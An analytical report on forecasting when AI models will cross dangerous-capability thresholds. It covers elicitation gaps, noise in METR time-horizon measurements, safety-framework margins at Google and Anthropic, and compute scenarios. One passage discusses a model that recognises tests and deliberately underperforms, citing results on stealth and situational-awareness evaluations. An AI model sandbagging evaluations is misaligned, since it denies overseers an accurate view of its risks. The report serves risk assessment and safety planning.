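Widening a forecast's range is a poor way to correct a wrong central estimate. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes on this measure. If Todd's six-hour forecast for the end of 2026 holds, the best models will then be less than half a doubling short of eight hours, so the panel's middle date is probably about three years late. If a four-year forecast were stretched by the same factor in both directions until it included reaching eight hours after ten months, its late end would move out to nearly 20 years. Updating the assumed pace of progress would correct the early end without pushing the late end out that far.

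*Predictive Credit* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasts of machine-learning experiments. In one comparison, the forecast ranges for accuracy widened from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59% to 61%, so most of the extra width must have covered values where few outcomes fell. Of the 111 forecasts that gave a direction, 109 predicted an improvement, and 65 of the 111 were right.

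Widening the range works less well for a missing scenario, such as a law that stops the largest training runs, because past errors don't show how much width to add. A planner who doubles the range as a precaution still doesn't know what event to watch for.

A range can also be too wide to be useful. In *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026), a worst-case bound that guaranteed full coverage had an interval score above 10, while the best valid method scored 0.28 (lower is better). A range of 1 to 200 months would almost certainly contain the planner's crossing date, but it wouldn't help the planner decide whether to start work this year or in five years.

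The objection that decision-makers act on narrow ranges is partly right. An executive who hears "7 to 42 months" may postpone the decision or choose whichever end suits the budget, whereas one who hears "about 17 months" starts a project. But the start date would then depend on precision that the forecaster doesn't have. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025), which deals with hazards such as floods, does not count a narrow range as an improvement if it covers too few outcomes. The executive doesn't need the whole range, because the late end doesn't affect when work must begin. The planner can report a one-in-six chance that the crossing comes before month 12, and add that five cases are too few to establish how much earlier it might come.

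## Allowing for ability that tests fail to bring out

Trend forecasts start from test scores, which are usually only a lower bound on a model's ability at the tested tasks. If a model solves a hacking problem, it has the ability to do so, unless it got lucky, had access to a leaked answer or was scored wrongly. A model that fails may also have the ability but have run out of time.

Users keep trying to get more ability out of a model after evaluators have stopped testing it. They write better prompts and build better *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work. If they have the model's weights, they can also train it further.

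In the fictional 15-month forecast, a four-hour time horizon doubles every five months until it reaches 32 hours. If a better scaffold would already raise today's horizon to eight hours, only two doublings remain, and models cross the 32-hour threshold in month 10. The company's own test, run without that scaffold, shows 16 hours in month 10 and 32 in month 15, as forecast. The company would then score its forecast as perfect, even though safeguards finished in month 15 would be five months late.

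The error is larger if newer models gain more from good elicitation than older ones did, because the measured trend is then too shallow as well as too low. If the horizon under the best elicitation doubles every four months while the measured horizon doubles every five, the crossing comes in month 8.

### Converting a missed gain into months

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for improvements that developers make after the main training run. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores higher once it can use a web browser. If a model without the browser would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the browser's *compute-equivalent gain* is C′ ÷ C.

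They ran no experiments, and the published results they used often gave only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, for example, was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, for extra training that used about 0.1% of the compute of the original run. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. Some also made the model need about 100 times as much compute to run.

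A gain in compute becomes a gain in time once a forecaster assumes how fast effective compute grows:

months = 12 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

| Gain that the test missed | Effective compute grows 4-fold a year | Effective compute grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 | 13.9 months | 8.4 months |
| 20 | 25.9 months | 15.6 months |

When growth is slower, ordinary progress takes more months to cover the same gap. The growth rate is uncertain enough to matter, as the error in Cotra's 2020 forecast showed.

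A forecast needs an allowance only for ability that current tests miss. The 2023 gains don't justify subtracting eight months from a current forecast, because step-by-step reasoning, tool use and training on human instructions are now standard and any competent test already includes them. A trend fitted to successive models, each tested with the best methods of its day, also includes the usual pace of such inventions.

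The gains also varied between tasks. Training on human instructions had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, equivalent to 43 months of progress at tenfold growth a year, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. A planner setting a margin for biology therefore needs gains measured on biology tasks.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Evaluators can miss ability by stopping a model too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget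 to the new limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | New limit, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
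| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Evaluators of software tasks already use large token budgets, which helps explain why the extra tokens added so little there. But HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, and a limit more than 600 times higher still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample contained only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

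The result that matters most for dangerous capabilities comes from a separate set of 71 hacking problems, on which all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Even this expensive test therefore gave only a lower bound on their ability. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately used simple methods, and a determined attacker might get more out of the models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most later ones kept improving. A fixed budget can therefore hide more of a newer model's ability than of an older one's, which makes the measured trend too shallow.

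However, their scoring may overstate what some users would gain, because it gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. Hackers can often see whether an attack has worked and try again, but a novice growing a virus can't easily check hundreds of suggestions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. The gap between the ability that tests measure and the ability that users could bring out is therefore probably wider for cyber thresholds than for biological ones.

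METR (2026) checked whether its time-horizon measurements understate what models can do, and found little evidence of this. It compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the horizon. METR thought a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might do better, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would equal about four and a quarter months of progress at the recent pace.

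Older evidence suggests the opposite. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics evaluate AI, cites 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on some agentic tasks. The two findings may well be compatible, because performance differs less between two mature scaffolds than between a mature scaffold and a poor one.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a much larger effect on cost. They analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs each model with several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, replacing a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, which they compare to about two years of falling prices. But on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the same change helped some models and harmed others, so evaluators can't apply one correction to every model.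 Forecasters also shouldn't apply the two years directly to the dates when they expect models to cross a threshold. A cheaper attack is available to more people, which matters for some thresholds, but the lower cost doesn't show that the best models can do anything new.

Evaluators can go further and train a model for the dangerous task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this kind of training on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The paper acknowledges that the results might still fall short of the model's maximum capability, because the training sets were limited in size and variety and the agents had only basic browser and terminal tools.

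### Margins in company policies

Google leaves a margin by setting an alert threshold below the critical level that calls for full safeguards. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before Google next assesses it. In principle, the margin has to cover both the progress expected between assessments and any ability that the tests miss. With effective compute growing tenfold a year and assessments every six months, progress alone takes up a factor of 3.2. If the tests also miss a twofold gain, the alert threshold has to be a factor of 6.3 below the critical level, and if they miss a fivefold gain, a factor of 16.

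Google's February 2025 framework used alert thresholds, and the April 2026 version keeps them. Both versions let the company test more often or move the alerts if progress makes the buffer too small, but neither sets a fixed size for the buffer. The newer version says evaluators should also supply computing power at the time of use, which addresses the problem McFadyen and colleagues measured. Google has also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including biology and AI research but not cyber, with safeguards proportionate to the smaller danger.

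Anthropic used to fix the interval between tests instead. Under its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic would fully reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, whichever came first. It counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an example, a fourfold rise takes seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would normally have come first.

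The calendar limit was originally three months. Anthropic doubled it in October 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The change is reasonable if teams use the extra time for better elicitation, but a longer interval also requires a larger buffer. If the next test had come after a fourfold rise, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have left a factor of only 1.5 for missed ability. Anthropic dropped that buffer in the same revision. In its 2025 policy, it instead told evaluators to leave some headroom, without specifying how much, in case somebody later improved a stolen or fine-tuned copy of the model.

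The current policy, version 3.4, mentions the fourfold rule only in its log of past changes. It still sets a schedule, under which Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The old rule was less exact than it looked, because effective compute was hard to measure and Anthropic had called its measurement an open research question. But outsiders could at least argue about whether compute had risen fourfold, and they have much less to go on in judging whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

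In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed a margin by extending the time-horizon trend six months ahead at an aggressive pace. It judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. The margin covers models not yet built as well as the one tested. But the assessment relied partly on what OpenAI had told METR about elicitation, and METR could not rule out a break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough.

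### Measuring the gap, and what the measurement misses

A planner can correct for a gap that stays about the same from model to model. To check whether it does, evaluators can test several models twice on relevant tasks, first with the usual method and then with the strongest elicitation a realistic attacker could afford. A stable gap passes the four tests for a correctable error, since its direction is known, its cause persists, and evaluators can collect the data well before the decision. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain from more tokens was close to zero for every model, so a forecaster can ignore it. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points but the spread between models was 11 points, so the average is a poor guide to the next model's gain.

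Suppose the planner's panel has already updated its pace and forecasts a biological crossing in month 17. The company tests its recent models twice and finds that its usual method misses a gain of about 2. At tenfold growth, the forecast moves to about month 13, and work on a nine-month safeguard has to start in month 4 instead of month 8. At fourfold growth, the forecast moves to month 11, and work has to start in month 2. Using the gain of 5 from the 2023 survey would put the crossing before month 9 even at tenfold growth, so the safeguard would be late even if work began today.

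Before moving the date, the planner should check that neither the panel nor a correction factor learned from past forecasts already allows for weak elicitation.

Techniques that nobody has invented yet are harder to allow for. The trend includes their average contribution, but not the date or size of the next large improvement. Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excluded such surprises: the test was whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A company that keeps the weights can restrict access when a new technique appears, but it loses that option once the weights are public. Every later technique will then work on the released model, so the margin before an open release has to cover years of inventions instead of the months until the next test.

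A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms may score just as badly under strong elicitation as under weak elicitation. The measured gap would then be zero even though the real gap was large, and a bigger token budget would only produce more misleading data. Training the model on the tasks may reveal more, because the training rewards success, but it isn't guaranteed to. Anthropic says it can't make guarantees about a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

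Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives some evidence about whether models have the skills to hide an ability in tests. The model solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without detection. These results are weak, but the model is a year old, and later models may do much better. No calculation can convert this risk into a number of months. Evidence from ordinary use can help, since a model that hides an ability in tests may still show it when doing real work. Google already uses its own research progress to judge the AI-research threshold, but for a different reason, which is that it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. There is no comparable record of ordinary use for biological weapons.

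### Whether margins trigger safeguards too early

Google's record is a good example for critics of fixed margins. Google found that three successive models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, met the alert threshold for cyber attacks but did not reach the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google still kept safeguards in place, with the usual burdens on the company and on honest users.

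But an alert set below the critical threshold is meant to come before a model crosses it, so it isn't a false alarm merely because the model turns out to be below that threshold. It should be judged by how long before the crossing it came. About ten months after Google's report, OpenAI placed Astra above its own Critical cyber threshold. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Still, if a developer on OpenAI's schedule had started work on a safeguard that takes nine months to build when Google reported its alert, it would have finished with about a month to spare.

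The biological case supports the critics more. Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, but later analysis showed that it had not. Google then revised its framework to follow real-world harm more closely. Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the new alert threshold, although Google kept its safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic anticipated this situation in its 2025 policy, warning that there might be "a substantial period" in which it couldn't rule out a crossing although its models weren't demonstrably close. In Active Site's trial, language models gave novices no significant help in the laboratory, which suggests that such a period can be long in biology.

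A single margin for every field would therefore be too large for some and too small for others. Eight months would be far too much for software tasks on which more tokens add almost nothing, and it might be too little for hacking problems on which every model was still improving at the token limit. A company can also make an early alert less burdensome by spending the first weeks on stronger elicitation and on designing safeguards, and restricting users only if it still can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic had another intermediate step for models just below a threshold, allowing less than the usual fourfold increase in training before the safeguards were ready.

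The April 2026 framework gives Google another way to avoid early safeguards. If a model sets off an alert but is still far from the critical level, and its risks remain acceptable, the company may update the alert threshold. That makes sense when stronger elicitation has failed to bring out more ability. If Google raised the threshold only because several models had set off the alert without reaching the critical level, it would be reducing the margin between the two as its models came closer to the critical level.

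## How test precision limits the dating of a crossing

Better elicitation raises test scores that are too low, but it does not remove *evaluation noise*, the random error that can make a measured score too high or too low. This noise arises because a test has a limited number of questions, a model may solve a question on one run and fail it on the next, and the human results used for comparison are uncertain. Forecasters and planners infer crossing dates from these scores, so the noise makes the dates uncertain as well.

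### From points to months

When scores rise at a steady rate,

error in the crossing date = error in the score ÷ rate at which scores rise.

If the best score on a test rises 20 points a year and a measurement is five points too high, models appear to cross the threshold three months early.

Suppose the planner's company has a test of 100 biology questions and treats 50% correct as its threshold. If the questions are a random sample of those it could have asked, the standard error at that score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 10 points each way. With scores rising 20 points a year, the company can date the crossing to within about six months. That is a large error when a safeguard takes nine months to build. The company would need 400 questions to halve it.

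Running the same questions again does little to reduce the standard error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the biology questions follow the same pattern, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each mixed one, two-thirds of the variance comes from which questions are in the test. Six runs per question, METR's usual number, would cut the standard error from 5 points to 4.2. Unlimited runs would cut it only to 4.1.

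Dating a crossing also gets harder as models approach a perfect score, because scores rise more slowly there. If the log-odds of success keep climbing at the pace that gives 20 points a year in the middle of the scale, scores rise only 1.6 points a year at 98% correct. The standard error of the 100-question test falls to 1.4 points at that level, but the 95% interval for the date still widens from six months either way to about 21 months.

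### An interval of 3.6 doublings

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the conversion uses a logarithm:

error in months = doubling time × log₂(measured horizon ÷ true horizon).

METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that this measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the interval covers about 25 months of progress. At four months per doubling, it covers about 15 months.

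The interval is also lopsided. With a four-month doubling time, a true horizon of 66 hours would put models ten months ahead of the estimate, while 5.3 hours would put them five months behind it. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy the measurement was.

METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve passes 50%. To locate that point, it needs long tasks that the model often fails. When METR measured Opus 4.6, its suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more and none took longer than 30 hours. The model could solve many of the longest tasks. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

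With so few long tasks, even the shortest ones affect the estimated horizon. In a March note, METR (2026) refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this credited the model with more successes than it had achieved, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. In January, METR (2026) released a version of the suite with 31 long tasks, up from 14. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model on METR's chart, shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1, or from about 14 months of progress to 8 at the four-month pace. Three weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6, which took the lead with an interval about as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before the update. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

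METR's published intervals leave out the uncertainty in estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. It calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, but it treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%. If Opus 4.6's interval also widens by 14% on a logarithmic scale, it grows by half a doubling, or two months of progress at one doubling every four months.

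METR's latest estimates come from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that the update still scores difficulty by human working time, but adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's would cover 13 months.

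If Astra's horizon of "a work week" means about 40 hours, then the older estimate of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 looks implausible, because Astra came out about seven months later and is much more capable. But comparisons between test suites are rough. When METR changed its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

### Which errors average out

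The table converts the main sources of noise into months, at four months per doubling. Their sizes come mostly from METR's March note and apply to the best models at that time.

| Source of error | Possible shift in the date | Do more runs remove it? | Does averaging over models remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck between runs of the same task | Small | Yes | Yes |
| One model's unusual strength on a few tasks | 3 months for Opus 4.6 | No | Mostly |
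| Choice of tasks for the suite | Often 4 months either way | No | No |
| Errors in human completion times | About 2 months, perhaps 0 to 5 | No | No |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 2.5 months | No | Only partly |

The second row comes from a check in which METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which contributes five tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A trend fitted to many models is less affected by one model's strength on a few tasks.

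Errors in the task suite affect the results for every model, so testing more models doesn't remove them. If the tasks that METR labels as 16 hours long really take experts 8, measured horizons near that length are double what they should be. METR found that 80% of its estimated task times are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest labels are especially likely to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

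METR estimated the effect of noise in the human task times by adding more noise, measuring the change, and extrapolating back to a suite with no noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR warns against relying on the exact figure. ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction: METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A planner therefore can't correct for errors in human times by shifting the date, because nobody has established which way to shift it.

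An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. That helps explain why ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons moved much more. But the choice of tasks can change the doubling time. With the January suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because old models scored lower and new ones higher. For a planner whose threshold is four doublings away, that moves the forecast crossing from month 22 to month 17.

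Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

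There is little sign so far that trends starting with GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, exaggerate the pace that followed, even though they include this easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour, and a year later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, a doubling every three and a half months or less.

A shared error matters less the further ahead a forecast looks. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, concludes that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. It also finds that this error shifts long-range timelines by at most about a year. The conversion rule gives a similar result: a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month pace. A year makes little difference to a forecast for the 2040s, but it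 is longer than the planner's lead time.

Adding more self-contained, automatically scored tasks would also not narrow the gap that Naam found between extrapolated horizons and real research work, because it would only make estimates of performance on such tasks more precise.

### Scoring forecasts against an uncertain date

Test noise can leave the date of a crossing uncertain even after it has happened. Suppose that in 2025 a panel forecast when models would reach an eight-hour horizon. METR's central estimates are 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months later. But eight hours lies inside both models' 95% intervals, so the first model to reach it may have been Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or a later one.

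Gaps in testing also make a crossing harder to date. METR says that it has limited capacity and may skip releases. At one point in 2026 it had no time-horizon measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If an unmeasured model is the first to cross a threshold, the chart will show the crossing only when METR measures a later model.

An uncertain crossing date makes forecasters look worse than they are. If the error in the recorded date is unrelated to the forecast error,

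measured squared error = true squared error + variance of the recorded date.

Suppose the recorded date has a standard deviation of 4 months. A forecaster whose true typical error is 8 months will then appear to have an error of 8.9 months, while one whose true typical error is 3 months will appear to have an error of 5. If errors follow a bell curve, the second forecaster's 80% ranges will contain only 56% of the recorded dates, even if they are correctly calibrated to the true dates, and anyone checking coverage will conclude that the forecaster is badly overconfident. Noise in the dates therefore worsens scores most for accurate forecasters and for short-range forecasts, which usually have the smallest errors.

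An organiser who knows the variance of the error in the recorded dates can subtract it from the average squared error of the forecasts. This works over many independent cases, though it can't identify which forecasts missed. It fails when the same suite resolves every case. If the suite measures horizons as twice their true length, it records every crossing one doubling time, or four months, too early, and an unbiased panel will seem to forecast four months late. A planner who calculates a correction factor from those cases will then move the next forecast earlier because of METR's error.

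Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by predicting the published number, such as the date when METR first reports a central estimate above eight hours. That question is easy to resolve, and forecasters can include the measurement noise in their range. But a company's safeguards have to be ready for what a model can do, which may differ from METR's estimate.

Anthropic's AI-research threshold shows how long the uncertainty can last. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the condition that the speed of AI progress has doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's study of the company that Anthropic had already met this condition. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

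Mowshowitz gives METR's overall estimate as roughly a twofold acceleration, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. The threshold is in the middle of that interval, so the data fit both a crossing and no crossing. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also had no decisive evidence that AI had driven the gain.

Measuring over a longer period reduces the error in the estimated rate of progress. With two equally noisy measurements, doubling the time between them halves the error. METR had about a year of data since the acceleration began. Another year at the same pace would narrow the interval considerably, but a company that waited for it would learn the crossing date a year too late to act on it.

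### What better tests could change

For a given test suite and budget, the error in dating a crossing cannot be reduced below some minimum. Better tests lower that minimum if their results arrive before the decision.

Measuring longer time horizons costs more because people must be timed on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR typically asks about four people to attempt each task. Timing four people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,800 hours of skilled work, or more than two working years, and some of the attempts would fail. A company whose training runs cost far more can afford this, but the expense explains why METR has so often estimated how long its longest tasks take people instead of timing them.

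Evaluators also have to start building longer tasks before models saturate the existing ones. METR enlarged its suite over the winter, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that period, already described the new version as nearly saturated. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. METR published a suite with much longer tasks in November, but for most of the time in between, the best models were at or beyond the range METR could measure well.

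A better scale might keep tests useful for longer. Zhou and colleagues designed their 18 scales of task difficulty without an upper limit, so that a score keeps its meaning when stronger models arrive. But their current rubrics put everything at level 5 or above into one group, and measuring a model still requires questions that it fails.

Faster progress makes the dating error smaller in months, but it shortens the time until the crossing by the same proportion. Suppose the threshold is a 96-hour horizon, three doublings above the estimate for Opus 4.6, and the safeguard takes nine months to prepare. At seven months per doubling, the expected crossing is in month 21, which leaves a year to commission better tests before work on the safeguard must begin. At four months per doubling, the crossing is expected in month 12, which leaves three months, hardly enough to design the tasks and time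 people on them. If the true horizon is already 66 hours, the crossing comes in month 4 at the slower pace and month 2 at the faster one, so the safeguard is late in both cases.

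## Forecasts conditional on compute, investment and policy

How soon models cross a threshold depends on the pace of progress, which depends on how much compute companies can buy, how long investors keep paying for it and what governments allow. Better tests can't settle how these factors will develop, but a forecaster can give a separate date for each set of assumptions about them.

The forecaster first defines a few mutually exclusive scenarios that together cover every case. A panel then estimates when the capability threshold would be crossed in each scenario, assuming that scenario happens, and only afterwards estimates how likely each scenario is. The scenarios need measurable boundaries. "Compute growth slows" is too vague to judge, so a scenario could instead specify that the compute used in the largest known training run grows less than twofold in a year, which Epoch AI could check.

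### How much of the spread lies between scenarios

Suppose the planner's panel gives these answers, which are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Expected crossing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth | 60% | Month 18 | 5 months |
| Constrained compute | 30% | Month 36 | 9 months |
| Policy pause | 10% | Month 60 | 12 months |

The weighted average is 27.6 months, a date that the panel doesn't expect under any of the scenarios. The spread around it follows from the *law of total variance*. If S is the scenario,

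Var(T) = E[Var(T | S)] + Var(E[T | S]).

The first term is the average variance within a scenario, and the second is the variance of the scenarios' expected dates. This is the rule that gave the value of a laboratory trial earlier, with the scenario in place of the trial's result. Here the two terms are

0.6 × 5² + 0.3 × 9² + 0.1 × 12² = 53.7

0.6 × 9.6² + 0.3 × 8.4² + 0.1 × 32.4² = 181.4

They sum to 235.1, so the overall standard deviation is 15.3 months, and 77% of the variance lies between scenarios.

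Someone who knew the scenario would have a typical error of 7.3 months, the square root of 53.7. A legislature about to vote on a pause knows part of the scenario, and a company that has signed its chip contracts for two years knows something about its own compute. The planner knows neither, so the 77% stays in the planner's irreducible error until events settle which scenario occurs. Assuming trend growth would make the planner's forecast worse, because the 80% range would run from about month 12 to month 24 but contain the crossing only about half the time.

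Keeping the scenario probabilities separate from the dates also shows what panel members disagree about. Suppose one member gives the three scenarios 80%, 15% and 5%, and another gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. Their overall dates are months 23 and 34 respectively, even though they agree on every date in the table. They disagree about chips and politics, so a biologist on the panel may not be able to help resolve this.

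Variance is a poor guide to which scenario matters for safeguards. If the planner learned that no pause was coming, the variance would fall from 235 to 116. But the date by which there is a 10% chance of a crossing would stay at about month 13, because nearly all the early crossings come from trend growth. The planner also has to calculate that date from the scenarios, because a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put it in month 8.

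### If compute grows more slowly

The most explicit conditional forecast of this kind comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that

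future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of time horizons. With constrained compute, the panel's date moves from month 18 to month 36, which matches this rule if compute growth halves today.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more distant thresholds because more of the doublings happen at the slower pace. If a horizon doubles every five months and compute growth halves after the first doubling, a threshold three doublings away moves from month 15 to month 25, and one six doublings away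 moves from month 30 to month 55.

Their evidence for the rule is limited. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. On logarithmic scales, a shared slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers used compute. They mostly inferred the horizons from other benchmarks, and don't consider the result decisive.

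That comparison tests the effect of training compute, but not whether less compute also slows the invention of better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, and their charts show compute growing at about the same rate as time horizons, roughly 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth halved and algorithms kept improving as before, the planner's crossing would move from month 18 to about month 24, rather than to month 36.

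The 2029 date also relied on a starting pace that is now out of date, with horizons doubling every seven months. METR's November figures, as Faisal reports them, give the best models a horizon of about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a month of work after about two more doublings, around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The rule linking compute to horizons could still be right, but conditioning on compute didn't correct the starting pace.

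Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* based its forecast on a different condition, the share of compute spending that goes to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share became sizable. A company can multiply a small budget quickly, but once that budget is a large part of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does. Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't include this shift. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Faisal reports for November, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared.

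### Investment and adjustable models

Investment affects the forecast mainly through the compute it buys. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 as of spring. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. An investment scenario should therefore state which companies keep growing, and for how long.

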